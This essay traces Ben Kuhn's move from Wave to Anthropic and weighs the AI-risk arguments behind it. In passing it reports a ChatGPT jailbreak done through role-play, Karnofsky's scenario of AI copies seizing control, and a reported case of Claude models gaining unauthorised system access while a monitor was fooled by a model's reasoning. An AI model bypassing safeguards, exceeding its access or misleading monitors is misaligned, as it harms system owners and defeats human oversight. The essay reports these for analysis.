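# Ben Kuhn's move from Wave to Anthropic and turn to AI safety

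## Effective altruism, Wave and Kuhn's views before 2023

Ben Kuhn is a software engineer and blogger who worked for about eight years at Wave, an African mobile-money company, and became its chief technology officer. In early 2023 Kuhn left for Anthropic, the AI company that develops the Claude models. Kuhn explained the reasons, chiefly the risks of advanced AI, in a short post, "Leaving Wave, joining Anthropic". By then Kuhn had belonged to the effective altruism community for more than a decade.

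Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find the most effective ways to help others. Many of its members give to health charities in poor countries, often on the advice of the charity evaluator GiveWell. Others hold to longtermism, the view that effects on humanity's whole future should weigh heavily in choosing what to work on. A longtermist can value a small reduction in the risk of human extinction above a large, certain benefit to people alive today, because extinction would also rule out every later generation. Longtermists see advanced AI as one of the dangers, so many of them support AI alignment, the work of making AI systems reliably do what their developers and users intend. Anthropic does alignment research, but it is also a frontier lab, a company that trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability. Wave, by contrast, sells mobile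 money, which lets people without a bank save, pay and send cash through phone accounts.

### Harvard, GiveWell and the 2013 critique

Kuhn first encountered the ideas behind EA in 2009, when the philosopher Peter Singer spoke at Kuhn's high school about the duty to help the global poor, but the talk did not persuade Kuhn. In an interview with Pablo Stafforini, *Ben Kuhn on the effective altruist movement*, Kuhn recalled reasoning with friends that Singer's argument required people to give away everything they did not need to survive. Singer plainly did not live like that, so the students dismissed him as a hypocrite. Kuhn reconsidered before the end of high school after reading an online essay on efficient charity, which led Kuhn to GiveWell.

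Kuhn reports joining the effective altruism community in about 2011. At Harvard, Kuhn became president of the student group later known as Harvard College Effective Altruism, largely because almost everyone else had left, and then ran it for two years with a co-president. Much of the job was sending cold emails to possible speakers, and nine in ten of the emails were unsuccessful.

Kuhn also interned at GiveWell for about four weeks over one winter break, studying whether programmes to promote breastfeeding in developing countries could be highly effective. Kuhn later told the writer Alexey Guzey that the answer was "maybe". Guzey published their conversation, which dates from the pandemic, as *Interview with Ben Kuhn about productivity, his college experience, job choice*. It is the fullest account of Kuhn's early career. Kuhn concluded from the internship that programming was a better fit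 than research, but found a role model in Holden Karnofsky, GiveWell's co-founder. Kuhn was impressed by how Karnofsky handled the clever, counterintuitive arguments then circulating among effective altruists. When Karnofsky found a conclusion ludicrous on common-sense grounds, he would then work out what was wrong with the case for it.

In December 2013 Kuhn published *A critique of effective altruism*, the best known of these early writings. It began as a "hypothetical apostasy", an exercise that the philosopher Nick Bostrom had proposed, in which people make the strongest case they can against their own beliefs. Kuhn warned readers that the harsh tone was part of the exercise and did not mean Kuhn planned to leave the movement, so the criticisms are weaker evidence of what Kuhn believed.

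Kuhn's central criticism was that effective altruists were "pretending to actually try". They had noticed that most people who want to improve the world take the first respectable option that comes to mind, but in Kuhn's view they then did much the same, picking whatever appealed to them that met EA's stricter standards. Kuhn's leading example was the choice of cause. All three of GiveWell's top charities worked in global health because that field had enough data to support a recommendation. Kuhn saw little reason to expect the best-measured cause to do the most good, and thought looser arguments suggested that preventing existential risks (threats to humanity's survival), vegetarian advocacy or open borders might do more. Kuhn also complained that the movement examined charities minutely but let people choose careers on gut feeling.

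Kuhn also criticized the movement's members as mostly white, upper-middle-class and drawn to mathematics, computer science or analytic philosophy, and said they dismissed unfamiliar criticism too quickly. He argued that as the movement grew, more people would join through social pressure and fewer through weighing the arguments, and that those who joined through social pressure would be slow to change their minds. He called the result "epistemic inertia". He proposed that the movement become more self-aware, and one commenter replied that this looked self-serving, since Kuhn was presumably good at introspection.

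Kuhn later backed away from some of these views, telling Stafforini that "pretending to actually try" was still a problem but probably not a huge one, and admitting to overconfidence about how much donors were giving to global health. Kuhn remained suspicious of beliefs that spread socially, and this suspicion comes up again in the reasoning about AI.

### Wave as a way of doing good

Kuhn's first full-time job was at Theorem, a firm that used machine learning to pick consumer loans to invest in. His plan was "earning to give", which meant taking a well-paid job and donating much of the salary. Kuhn told Guzey that the plan lost its appeal once he fully realized that Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and a major EA donor, already had $8 billion. In 2015 Kuhn moved to Wave as its second engineer.

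Wave grew out of Sendwave, an app for sending money from the United States to Kenya. Sendwave delivered the money through M-Pesa, the mobile-money system of the Kenyan telecom Safaricom. When the founders tried other African countries, they found the mobile-money systems there expensive and unreliable, so they decided to build their own. A Wave customer hands cash to an agent, typically a local shopkeeper, who credits the customer's phone account. The customer can then send the money to someone else, who can withdraw it from another agent. Agents cost far less to set up than bank branches. In 2020 the biggest banks in Senegal had about 40 branches each, while Wave had more than a hundred times as many agents.

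Wave is a for-profit, venture-backed company, which is not what people usually think of as EA work. Ben Kuhn and Lincoln Quirk, a co-founder of Wave, said on the Effective Altruism Forum in 2020 that its founders and employees nonetheless worked on it "primarily for EA reasons". They believed that a company able to raise tens of millions of dollars from investors could reach far more poor people than a charity could. 80,000 Hours, an EA organisation that gives career advice, carried Wave's vacancies on its job board, though Kuhn said it listed them among the promising jobs rather than the best.

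A cheaper payment app could reduce poverty most obviously by lowering fees. Wave charged nothing to deposit or withdraw and a flat 1% to send, which Kuhn believed made it about 80% cheaper than Orange Money, its main rival in Senegal, for typical amounts. Faster access to cash could also help. Kuhn liked to tell the story of a fish trader whose old mobile-money agent often ran short of cash, so each sale tied up the trader's money for two days. With an agent who always had cash, the cycle took one day, and the same capital bought twice as much fish. Kuhn acknowledged that the trader was a composite of several customers. The doubling also holds only for a business limited only by a lack of ready cash.

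The best independent evidence comes from Kenya, where the economists Tavneet Suri and William Jack estimated in 2016 that M-Pesa had lifted 2% of households out of poverty, which Quirk and Kuhn put at almost a million people. But that estimate measures the effect of introducing mobile money to a country that had none. Senegal already had Orange Money, so Wave's own contribution there has to come from being cheaper and better.

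Kuhn estimated that contribution in a Wave blog post that the EA Forum's page on the company dates to July 2021. When Wave launched in Senegal, its average transfer would have cost three to five times as much on the largest existing system. Kuhn calculated that, across Wave's millions of monthly users, the difference added up to savings of more than $200 million a year, or around 1% of Senegal's GDP.

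This is a company estimate from a post meant to attract job applicants, and Kuhn did not publish the transaction volumes needed to check it. The method probably overstates the savings a little, because it applies the old rate to every transfer, although people would have made fewer transfers at that rate. Rivals had also cut their prices by the time Kuhn wrote, which narrows the difference between their prices and Wave's, though Wave deserves some credit for those cuts. Kuhn described savings equal to 1% of GDP as a 1% rise in GDP, but some of that money simply moved from telecoms to their former customers. Even half the estimated savings would be an extraordinary result for one company. Wave had become the largest mobile-money provider in Senegal by February 2022.

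### Giving money away

Working at Wave changed how Kuhn thought about donating. On a web page titled *giving*, Kuhn reports a pledge to give at least 10% of income through Giving What We Can, an EA membership group. By 2016 the target was 50%. Kuhn gave $26,000 that year, missing the target mainly because of a large payment to buy Wave shares through employee stock options. $20,000 went to a donor-advised fund (a charitable account that pays out to charities over time) run by Nick Beckstead and another donor, $5,000 to GiveWell to pass on as it saw fit, and $1,000 to GiveDirectly, which gives cash to poor households.

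Kuhn gave most of the money to people who would choose where it went. Kuhn reasoned that spending long hours comparing charities would be a poor use of time, because Kuhn did good mainly through the job at Wave and had no special talent for comparing charities anyway. There was some evidence for the lack of special talent. Looking through the past grants of Beckstead's fund, Kuhn found many to organisations that now seemed to be doing good work, but Kuhn had still been sceptical of the recipients when the fund made almost all of those grants.

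Kuhn met the 50% goal in both 2017 and 2018. Each year he planned to put 80% of the donations in a personal donor-advised fund, with the recipient left open, and to give 18% to GiveWell's top charities and 2% to GiveWell itself. After living in Senegal for a year, he felt "pretty disconnected" from the EA community and out of touch with the latest thinking on where to give.

### The essay on *Why Nations Fail*

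Before 2023, Kuhn came closest to a public position on longtermism in a 2019 review of *Why Nations Fail*, by the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson. He opens by saying that effective altruists talked as though there were two worldviews, each with one favourite cause: "short-termists" scaled up proven health programmes and "long-termists" worked on existential risk. Kuhn thought each label covered a bundle of separate beliefs that tended to go together but didn't logically have to. The typical short-termist discounts the future heavily, trusts track records and existing trends, distrusts strange-sounding claims, prefers known problems to hypothetical ones and wants fast feedback. The typical long-termist leans the other way on all of these.

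Kuhn then describes a person who mixes them, doubting weird claims and hypothetical risks but willing to reason from first principles and work on a long time scale. Kuhn suggests that such a person would still choose global poverty, but would see malaria nets as treating a symptom and ask why some countries stay poor. South Korea was once as poor as anywhere in Africa, and putting the slowest-growing countries on its path would do more than any single health campaign.

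Acemoglu and Robinson argue that a country's growth depends on its institutions. Countries stagnate when a small elite can seize whatever others produce, and grow when power is spread widely enough to stop it. Kuhn found the theory compelling but gave "almost zero weight" to the empirical literature, because there are only about 200 countries and growth changes institutions as much as institutions change growth. Kuhn still thought the problem tractable and proposed funding independent investigative journalism in Senegal, but admitted that the idea was based on a couple of hours' talk with Senegalese colleagues and might make things worse.

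Kuhn's review doesn't quite settle whether Kuhn held the mixed position. It introduces the position with "What if you share" and continues in the conditional, and its first-person claims are all about development. Kuhn's doubts about EA's reliance on randomised trials are clear enough, but the review attributes doubts about existential risk to an imagined reader. Kuhn also posted the review on the EA Forum, where one reader pointed out that a person with these views might just as well work on nuclear war, which has long-term effects and is not hypothetical.

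Kuhn's comments to Guzey give better support for the first-principles half of the position. Kuhn said that watching Wave succeed had weakened an old habit of deferring to base rates and efficient markets. Friends had argued that Wave's shares would probably not be worth much because most start-ups fail. Kuhn disagreed after looking at the business itself, and the shares rose a great deal. Kuhn recommended this style of thinking for choosing a career, but not for everything, because it takes detailed knowledge that is hard to acquire.

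### Remarks on AI risk before 2023

There is very little on AI risk itself. The 2013 critique mentions existential risk as a cause that might be better than global health, but does not name AI. Two blog posts from 2015 come near the subject but don't pursue it. In "Against civilizational inadequacy", Kuhn took issue with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer best known for warnings about AI, over the habit of assuming that society is too incompetent to have noticed obvious problems. The example was a false alarm about asparagus. In the sequel, "More on civilizational inadequacy", Kuhn quoted an argument that a good outcome from artificial general intelligence (AI that can match people across most mental tasks) looks harder than tasks society already fails at, such as making organ donation the default. Kuhn replied that default donation would not achieve much anyway, which may undermine the example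 but does not address the claim about AI.

The AI company OpenAI comes up in the 2020 question-and-answer session as an example in a discussion of for-profit companies. It is listed with SpaceX and two makers of meat substitutes among firms likely to have very large impacts, and cited again as an organisation that had $1 billion in nonprofit commitments but still had to become a for-profit, with capped returns, to grow. Neither remark mentions the risks of AI. Kuhn joked to Guzey that founding the Harvard group might have slightly lowered the chance of "an unaligned artificial intelligence" turning Kuhn into paperclips, a stock example of an AI pursuing a pointless goal at humanity's expense. Kuhn also described longtermist work as valuable "under this one worldview", with poverty and animal welfare valuable under others, and said that anyone interested in AI risk would find plenty of interesting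 work.

An online index of 236 posts by Kuhn contains no title about AI risk from before the move to Anthropic, although several posts are about the practice of machine learning. Some posts may mention AI risk in passing without naming it in the title. Still, Kuhn had known the community where people argued about AI risk since about 2011, had worked in machine learning, and wrote at length about most things that seemed important, so the lack of such titles probably means that AI was not a priority. It does not show that Kuhn had examined the case for AI risk and rejected it.

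## Early 2023: why AI risk became the priority

*Leaving Wave, joining Anthropic* gives two reasons for Kuhn's move, both of which had developed over the previous few months. The post is undated, but it discusses ChatGPT, which OpenAI released on 30 November 2022, and describes Claude as still in private beta, which ended on 14 March 2023. It also mentions plans for "later this year", so it almost certainly dates from between January and mid-March 2023.

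### Two reasons for leaving

Kuhn says that Wave had hired and trained enough people to take over every part of the chief technology officer's job, from building the product to hiring and organising teams, and that they no longer needed much help. Recent progress in AI, Kuhn adds, had raised doubts about whether the transition to advanced AI was "on track to go well for society".

The decision probably depended on both reasons, though Kuhn doesn't say so outright. Kuhn was "still just as excited" about Wave and thought most of its important work lay ahead, so being dispensable there was a reason to leave only if something else looked more important. The worry about AI would have been harder to act on a few years earlier, when losing a senior engineer could have set back a service that millions of people later used.

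Part of this reasoning is what effective altruists call replaceability, the argument that taking a job changes little because someone else would otherwise have done it. By that argument, Wave's customers lost only the difference between what Kuhn would have done for them and what Kuhn's successors did, and Kuhn thought this difference had become small. This is Kuhn's own assessment, and people who want to leave a job have some motive to believe they won't be missed. But Kuhn does not write like someone looking for a way out, and calls the decision the hardest of Kuhn's life.

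Kuhn was giving up close friends, colleagues and mentors, and his part in work that was far from finished. The value of Wave's transfers exceeded 70% of GDP in only one of its potential markets. This percentage counts the full amount transferred, so it isn't comparable with the estimated savings of 1% of Senegal's GDP. Kuhn points out that it can go well above 100%, because GDP excludes some transfers, such as gifts. By this measure, Wave could still grow in its strongest market and had more room to grow in the others.

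### The argument about AI

Kuhn's case for worrying takes up only a few sentences. Laid out in steps, it is roughly this:

1. Large language models are reaching human level at new tasks faster than anyone expected.
2. Their developers can guarantee almost nothing about how the models will behave.
3. The best safeguards available, such as those on ChatGPT, are easy to bypass.
4. If the scaling laws continue to hold, models will soon be capable enough for these weaknesses to be dangerous.

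AI progress did surprise forecasters, though "faster than anyone expected" is an exaggeration, since a few people had predicted rapid progress. In 2021 the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt commissioned professional forecasters to predict scores on several AI benchmarks. They expected the best model to solve about 13% of a set of competition mathematics problems by mid-2022, but it solved 50%.

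Developers cannot guarantee how a language model will behave because they don't write out the rules it follows. Training adjusts billions of numbers until the model's output improves, and developers then learn what the model does mainly by testing it. Testing can reveal bad behaviour but cannot rule it out. Users also got around ChatGPT's safeguards within days of its release. They asked it to play a character who had no rules, and it gave answers it was supposed to refuse.

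Kuhn writes that at ChatGPT's level of capability, the situation was "concerning but not catastrophic". A chatbot that ignored its safeguards in early 2023 could be offensive or give harmful advice, but it could do little else. The argument therefore depends mostly on extrapolation to more capable models, without which it shows only that the product was unreliable.

The argument also depends on Kuhn's unstated premise that safety methods will not improve as quickly as the models do. If they did, the weaknesses of 2023 would be weak evidence about the models of 2026. Kuhn presumably thought that safety would lag by default but that more people working on it could help, because otherwise changing jobs would have been pointless.

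### What scaling laws can and cannot predict

Scaling laws are measured relationships between a language model's prediction error and its size, training data and computing power. In the first stage of training, called pretraining, the model learns by predicting the next word (or piece of a word) in an enormous body of text. Its error, or loss, is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the word that came next. A model that always gave the right word a probability of 1 would have a loss of zero.

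In its simplest form the law is

L = L₀ × C^(−α)

where L₀ is the starting loss, C is the amount of computing power as a multiple of the starting amount, and α is a small number that researchers estimate from experiments. Suppose the loss starts at 3.0 and α is 0.046. Each tenfold increase in computing power then cuts the loss by 10%:

| Computing power | Loss | Equivalent to guessing among |
|---|---|---|
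| 1× | 3.00 | 20 equally likely words |
| 10× | 2.70 | 15 |
| 100× | 2.43 | 11 |
| 1,000× | 2.19 | 9 |

The last column is the perplexity, or e raised to the power of the loss. The starting loss is invented, but the rate of improvement is close to one that a team including Jared Kaplan, later a co-founder of Anthropic, measured in 2020. More detailed versions of the law add a minimum loss, because no model can predict text perfectly. The laws were striking because the same curve held over many orders of magnitude, so a developer could train some small models and estimate the loss of a much larger one before paying to train it.

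Kuhn needs two more assumptions to get from this curve to danger in "a surprisingly short time." The first is that developers will keep adding computing power quickly, since the law contains no dates. That was reasonable in 2023, when investors were putting large sums into the field. The second, which is harder to justify, is that lower loss will bring particular dangerous abilities. The table doesn't show whether a model with a loss of 2.19 can write a working computer virus or deceive the people testing it.

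Researchers still disagree about how much loss reveals. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, argues that most AI methods draw on an intelligence that comes from training a good predictor, so progress in prediction is key to understanding progress in AI. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) agrees that loss can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. He adds that it leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to do things like solve science problems and write code.

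OpenAI's models show how large that gap can be. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) goes through the company's figures and finds little difference in loss between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years apart. He concludes that nearly all of OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came from later training and from models that reason at length before answering. He also quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky's remark that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which level of loss. Kuhn could use the scaling laws to argue that models would become much more capable, but not to predict which dangers would arrive or when.

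### Karnofsky's argument and change of mind

Kuhn refers readers to Holden Karnofsky's blog series "The Most Important Century" for a fuller and more rigorous version of the argument. Karnofsky, whom Kuhn had admired since interning at GiveWell, wrote the series in 2021 while running Open Philanthropy, one of the largest funders of effective altruist causes.

Karnofsky begins by arguing that the present is already a very strange time. The world economy has grown by a few per cent a year for a couple of centuries, which feels normal but can't last. At 2% a year, it would be about 3 × 10⁷⁰ times its present size after 8,200 years, and the galaxy probably has fewer atoms than that. People alive today therefore should not treat their own era as a guide to what is possible.

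Karnofsky then considers AI that could do everything humans do to advance science and technology. For most of history, more people meant more ideas, which produced more resources, which supported more people. That loop broke when richer families began having fewer children. AIs that do research could restore it, because developers can copy software as soon as they have the computers to run it, and Karnofsky thinks this could cause an explosion of new technology within years or decades. He calls AI transformative if it is powerful enough to change society on the scale of the industrial revolution, and he put the chance of developing it at more than 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two-thirds by 2100. He drew heavily on work by Ajeya Cotra, then a colleague at Open Philanthropy, who had compared the computing power needed to train such a system with estimates of what the human brain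 uses.

If this is right, whoever or whatever controls the AI systems could shape civilisation for a very long time. In a follow-up post in 2022, Karnofsky argued that the systems themselves might take control, even if they were no cleverer than people. The computers used to train the first human-level AI could then run several hundred million copies of it for a year. If those copies shared a goal that conflicted with human interests, they would amount to a hostile population inside the world's computer systems.

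This fills a gap in Kuhn's short version, which explains why models might misbehave but not why that would be a catastrophe. Karnofsky's series is also more longtermist than Kuhn's post. Kuhn writes about the transition going well "for society" and never mentions future generations, and someone who cared only about people alive today could accept every step of his argument.

Both Karnofsky's arguments and his history impressed Kuhn. According to Kuhn, Karnofsky had at first found the danger "wild and unlikely" but now spent more time worrying about it than about anything else. The public record broadly fits this account. In 2012 Karnofsky published a long critique of the Singularity Institute, the small AI-risk charity that Yudkowsky had co-founded, explaining why GiveWell would not recommend it. One of his main objections was that advanced AI could be a tool that only gave advice, much as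 Google Maps suggests a route but does not drive the car.

By 2016 Karnofsky had made AI risk a major priority at Open Philanthropy, and he explained the reversal in his essay *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About*. He had assumed that AI experts had good reasons for being unconcerned but weren't bothering to state them, and he had thought the distinction between tools and agents might be one of those reasons. As he got to know the field, he came to believe that the experts had no such reasons. In early 2023, around the time Kuhn left Wave, Karnofsky took leave from Open Philanthropy to work directly on AI safety.

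### How much a change of mind is worth

A careful sceptic's change of mind is stronger evidence for a claim when it would have been unlikely if the claim were false. Suppose Kuhn was initially 10% confident that AI risk deserved to be a top priority, and that a sceptic like Karnofsky, after studying the question, would have a 40% chance of being persuaded if the claim were true and a 10% chance if it were false. News that the sceptic had been persuaded should then raise Kuhn's confidence to about 31%. If the sceptic had a 30% chance of being persuaded even when the claim was false, perhaps because many friends already believed it, the same news should raise Kuhn's confidence only to about 13%.

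Karnofsky was closer to the favourable case for three reasons. He had set out his objections in public, so changing his mind meant admitting a mistake. Kuhn had watched him take apart clever arguments for odd conclusions, so Karnofsky was less likely than most people to fall for one. And he published his reasons for changing his mind, so Kuhn and others could check them.

Karnofsky's social ties, however, make it harder to treat his view and those of Anthropic's founders as independent evidence of the danger. He is married to Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, and Fortune (2025) reported that he had once been a roommate of Dario Amodei, its chief executive. Karnofsky later joined the company too. He wasn't defending Anthropic when he changed his mind in 2016, five years before it existed, but Dario Amodei was already advising Open Philanthropy on AI, so some of the same conversations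 informed both Karnofsky's view and the founders'.

There is also a selection problem, because people in the effective altruism community were much more likely to hear about a prominent convert to AI risk than about someone who looked into it for a few months, found it unconvincing and went back to other work. Karnofsky's skill at judging charities also may not carry over well to forecasting transformative AI, since forecasters have no past cases of it to learn from.

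I would be too harsh to call Kuhn's reasoning mere deference, though.

Kuhn gives an argument before mentioning Karnofsky, and says that Karnofsky's change of mind "really got my attention". That was about the right response, because a conversion like Karnofsky's is a good reason to spend some weeks studying a subject but a weaker reason to change careers. Still, Kuhn calls Karnofsky "one of the main people who convinced me". Kuhn's record as a donor had also given Kuhn some reason to trust other people's judgement.

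### The premises in late 2026

Kuhn was right to expect rapid progress, though scaling laws explain only part of it. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the field, found that progress had sped up on three of its four measures of AI ability at around the time that reasoning models appeared. Improvement in pretraining sped up later. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analysed 13 OpenAI models for METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems. Loss on a fixed sample of OpenAI's code fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. This change does not contradict the scaling laws, which relate loss to computing power, not dates. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, suggests that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two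 years of research at once. According to Mowshowitz, the philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the acceleration is a measurement artefact, though Mowshowitz doubts this.

The claim that developers can guarantee very little has also held up. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic examined cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems during security tests. Its pre-release audits had not predicted misbehaviour this severe, and it found no single root cause. In a simulated version of the worst case, the model responsible took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models still did so about 30% of the time. Anthropic called the incidents serious, but the models kept to their assigned tasks and did not hide what they had done. Safeguards have improved more than Kuhn's argument might suggest. Anthropic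 found that filters on one of its released models would have blocked all three incidents it studied closely, although a separate monitor would have missed the worst one because it accepted the model's reasoning that nothing real was at stake.

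## Choosing Anthropic, and the worry about speeding up the AI race

After deciding that AI was dangerous, Kuhn looked for AI alignment organisations where the engineering leadership skills learned at Wave seemed most useful. Kuhn found Anthropic "the clear standout" but does not name the other candidates.

The second step probably influenced the decision most. Knowing how to hire engineers and organise them into teams is of little use to a research group of a dozen theorists but very useful to a company that trains large language models, because training depends on complicated software running across thousands of chips. Anyone with Kuhn's skills who applied this test would tend to end up at a company that builds powerful models, and such companies can speed up the AI race.

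Anthropic was then about two years old and fairly small, though growing quickly. It had a language model similar to the one behind ChatGPT but no comparable public product. Claude was in private beta, and outsiders could find examples of its answers on Twitter. The company also did safety research, such as training its models to be more helpful, less harmful and more honest.

Apart from the mission, the team excited Kuhn most. Kuhn had first heard of Anthropic because it employed more people Kuhn thought "super cool" than any company except Wave, which had an advantage because Kuhn knew all its engineers. Kuhn joined without a fixed role, planning to start on whatever seemed most useful. A strong team is a good reason to expect a company to succeed, but its success is good only if the company makes the world better.

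### Kuhn's reservations

Kuhn was not sure about that, and said so in a sidebar to the post. Kuhn wanted to avoid contributing to an information cascade, in which people copy one another's choices until a shared belief looks better supported than it is. Joining Anthropic did not mean strongly endorsing everything the company did. Much of Kuhn's excitement came from "the vetting of other people I trust" rather than from working through the arguments independently.

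The warning is useful because readers tend to count each new recruit as an independent endorsement. If ten people join a company because the same two friends approve of it, the company has two independent endorsements but appears to outsiders to have twelve. Kuhn had worried about beliefs spreading this way since the 2013 critique of effective altruism. Readers still could not tell how much to discount Kuhn's choice, because Kuhn did not name the trusted people.

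Kuhn's most specific reservation was that Anthropic "probably has at least some effect" of speeding up the race to develop transformative AI. Kuhn thought the company tried to be thoughtful about this, for example by holding back the release of its chat model. Most people who advised Kuhn thought Anthropic's existence did more good than harm, but some were quite uncertain.

That is fairly weak support for such a big decision. Kuhn's advisers may well have moved in the same circles as the people Kuhn admired at Anthropic, in which case they were partly approving of their friends. To Kuhn's credit, the post also mentions the doubters.

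Kuhn had relied on other people's judgement when choosing where to donate in 2016, but had recommended thinking about careers from first principles, as Kuhn had done with Wave. Kuhn knew Wave from working there, but was "not very familiar with the space" of AI safety and thought it was complicated. Kuhn meant to form an independent view of Anthropic eventually and expected this to take a while. Kuhn would therefore have to form that view as an employee, which would make some conclusions more comfortable than others.

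### The race through the minefield

Kuhn put the phrase "race through the minefield" in quotation marks. It almost certainly comes from Holden Karnofsky, whose writing on AI had helped persuade Kuhn of the danger. Karnofsky's *Racing through a minefield* appeared on 22 December 2022, probably only weeks before Kuhn left Wave.

Karnofsky compares AI development to a race through a minefield. Every developer hopes to be ahead of the others, but anyone who moves too quickly can set off a mine, and a single mine can endanger all the racers. Going slowly doesn't make a developer safe, because a less careful rival may set one off.

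Karnofsky divides developers into cautious ones, who take seriously the risk that AI systems will develop dangerous aims of their own, and incautious ones. He hopes the cautious developers together will always be strong enough to stop the incautious ones from causing a catastrophe. They might need powerful AI for that, so they have to keep up without moving so fast that they cause the catastrophe themselves.

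He then says cautious developers could work on alignment, look for evidence of danger and warn others about it, make deals with rivals to avoid racing, and support government monitoring of dangerous projects. Once they were confident their own systems were safe, they could use them to defend against unsafe ones. He also says they should be careful what they reveal, since news of an impressive system could spur incautious developers to race harder. By that reasoning, holding back Claude was a sensible precaution.

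Markets reward little of this. Even if a safe system took only about 10% more effort to build than a dangerous one, Karnofsky would find the situation nerve-wracking, because so many developers might skip the extra work. He was therefore excited about companies whose governance would let them make decisions that cost them money.

The minefield argument gives a careful company a reason to stay in the race, but it gives the same reason to every company that merely believes it is careful. Karnofsky says in a footnote that a developer could easily conclude, "My systems are safer than others'; I should go for it." An outsider thinking of joining such a company has to judge whether its confidence is justified, and in early 2023 Kuhn was leaving much of that judgement to others.

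### Why a safety company would build powerful models

Anthropic set out its own case in *Core Views on AI Safety*, published in March 2023, around the time Kuhn joined. The company expected the computing power used to train the largest models to grow about a thousandfold in five years, and thought there was a greater than 10% chance of broadly human-level AI within a decade. It said that nobody knew how to train very powerful systems to behave well reliably, and that competition might push companies or countries to deploy systems they could not trust.

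Anthropic argued that safety researchers needed large models to work on. Some problems may arise only when a system is close to human level. Some safety techniques also need a capable model. In Constitutional AI, for example, a model criticises and revises its own answers according to written principles. And if AI did turn out to be dangerous, people around the world would want compelling evidence before agreeing to stop developing it, and that evidence might be hard to produce with weak models.

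Anthropic did not claim to know how hard alignment would be, and it planned for optimistic scenarios, in which existing techniques are nearly enough, pessimistic ones, in which the problem may be impossible to solve, and everything in between. An employee answering questions on the forum LessWrong said that views within the company averaged out to a roughly even spread across that range. The employee called a one-in-three chance of the pessimistic scenario "absolutely terrifying".

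A reader there pointed out that the scenarios call for opposite policies. Training ever larger models does little harm and teaches researchers a lot if alignment is easy, but it is reckless if alignment is nearly impossible. The reader mentioned an experiment in which models could barely add three-digit numbers, but slightly larger ones were 80% accurate. Dangerous abilities might arrive just as suddenly, so the reader wanted Anthropic to stop scaling until it understood how existing models had acquired their abilities. This is a serious objection. Anthropic didn't know which scenario it was in, which is a reason for caution, but its plan required it to keep building.

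Another reader thought that Anthropic and OpenAI, the two companies that talked most about safety, were speeding each other up. This reader had heard from an Anthropic employee that the company wanted to stay near the front of the field so its research would be relevant, but not at the very front, to avoid accelerating the race.

Other readers gave Anthropic credit for not releasing Claude before ChatGPT, even though a release would have brought it money and attention. One doubted that the restraint had achieved much, and guessed there was about a 30% chance that OpenAI developed ChatGPT largely because someone there had seen or heard about a demonstration of Claude. If that is right, Anthropic sped up the race just by building an impressive model, even though it kept the model private.

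### What Kuhn's essay on replaceability implies

Years before joining Anthropic, Kuhn had rejected the comfort that replaceability arguments offer. Someone with doubts about Anthropic might have found that comfort in the thought that another engineer would presumably have taken the job. *Replaceability arguments are overblown* responded to effective altruists who thought it acceptable to work in a harmful industry and donate the salary, since the industry would do the same harm without them.

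Kuhn first objected that many firms have no fixed number of positions and hire everyone who meets their standard, so an extra good applicant means an extra employee. Kuhn gave the trading firm Jane Street as an example, but did not consider it unethical.

The second objection applies to firms that do respond to the price of labour. When one more person enters a job market, pay falls very slightly. Employers then hire a few more people, and a few other workers go elsewhere. In the standard model, the net number of extra people employed is

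f = e_d / (e_s + e_d)

where e_d measures how strongly employers respond to a change in pay and e_s how strongly workers do. (Kuhn used the same fraction for the share of the economic gains that goes to workers.) If e_d is 3 and e_s is 1, each newcomer adds three-quarters of a worker. If a firm hires everyone above its standard, e_d is in effect infinite and f is 1. Full replaceability would need f to be zero. Kuhn's last objection was that real hiring decisions are too opaque for anyone to work out the effect cleanly.

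Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, replied in the comments that f is typically between 0.2 and 0.8, so people should discount their impact without treating it as negligible. Another commenter, Paul, argued that firms raise their hiring standards when more good people enter the field, which brings f back below 1. But Todd (2015) moved closer to Kuhn's position in *‘Replaceability’ isn't as important as you might think (or we've suggested)*, because skilled jobs often go unfilled when the best candidate turns them down.

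Kuhn did not apply the essay to Anthropic in the post about leaving Wave, so the application here is an inference. Let v be the value of what Kuhn does in the job, counting both the help to safety and the harm from a faster race, and let r be the value of what a displaced candidate would have done there. Leaving aside what each of them would have done elsewhere, the effect of joining is

v − (1 − f) × r

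Suppose the harm slightly outweighs the help, so that v is −2, and that f is one half. If the other candidate would have done the same work, joining has an effect of −1, half of v. If the other candidate would have been much more careless, with r at −6, the effect is +1, so joining does some good even though the company does harm. But if Anthropic was hiring every good engineering leader it could find, f is 1 because joining displaces nobody, and the effect is the full −2.

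In early 2023 Anthropic was growing quickly and few people had built a large engineering organisation, so f was probably high. If so, Kuhn could not have dismissed the effect on the race by arguing that it would have happened anyway. The decision had to rest on Anthropic being good for the world, or on Kuhn's own work there being unusually good, and Kuhn admitted to having no settled view on whether Anthropic was good for the world.

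This is consistent with what Kuhn thought about leaving Wave. According to the essay, replaceability can hold in particular cases, and at Wave Kuhn knew the successors and had helped train them.

### Joining, staying and leaving

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who moved from Open Philanthropy to Anthropic in November 2025 to help design Claude's character, gives the fullest defence of a choice like Kuhn's. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) writes that Anthropic is probably good for the world, though he is less sure than he would like to be. A frontier lab can study dangerous behaviour in the newest models, set an example for the industry and credibly tell governments how bad things are. Carlsmith judges that these benefits outweigh Anthropic's contribution to the race. He feels worse about the industry when he imagines it without Anthropic, but adds that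 a fair comparison must include what Anthropic's staff would be doing instead.

He also argues that the question isn't decisive, because someone can do good through their own work even at a harmful organisation. He thinks some safety researchers at other companies are doing this.

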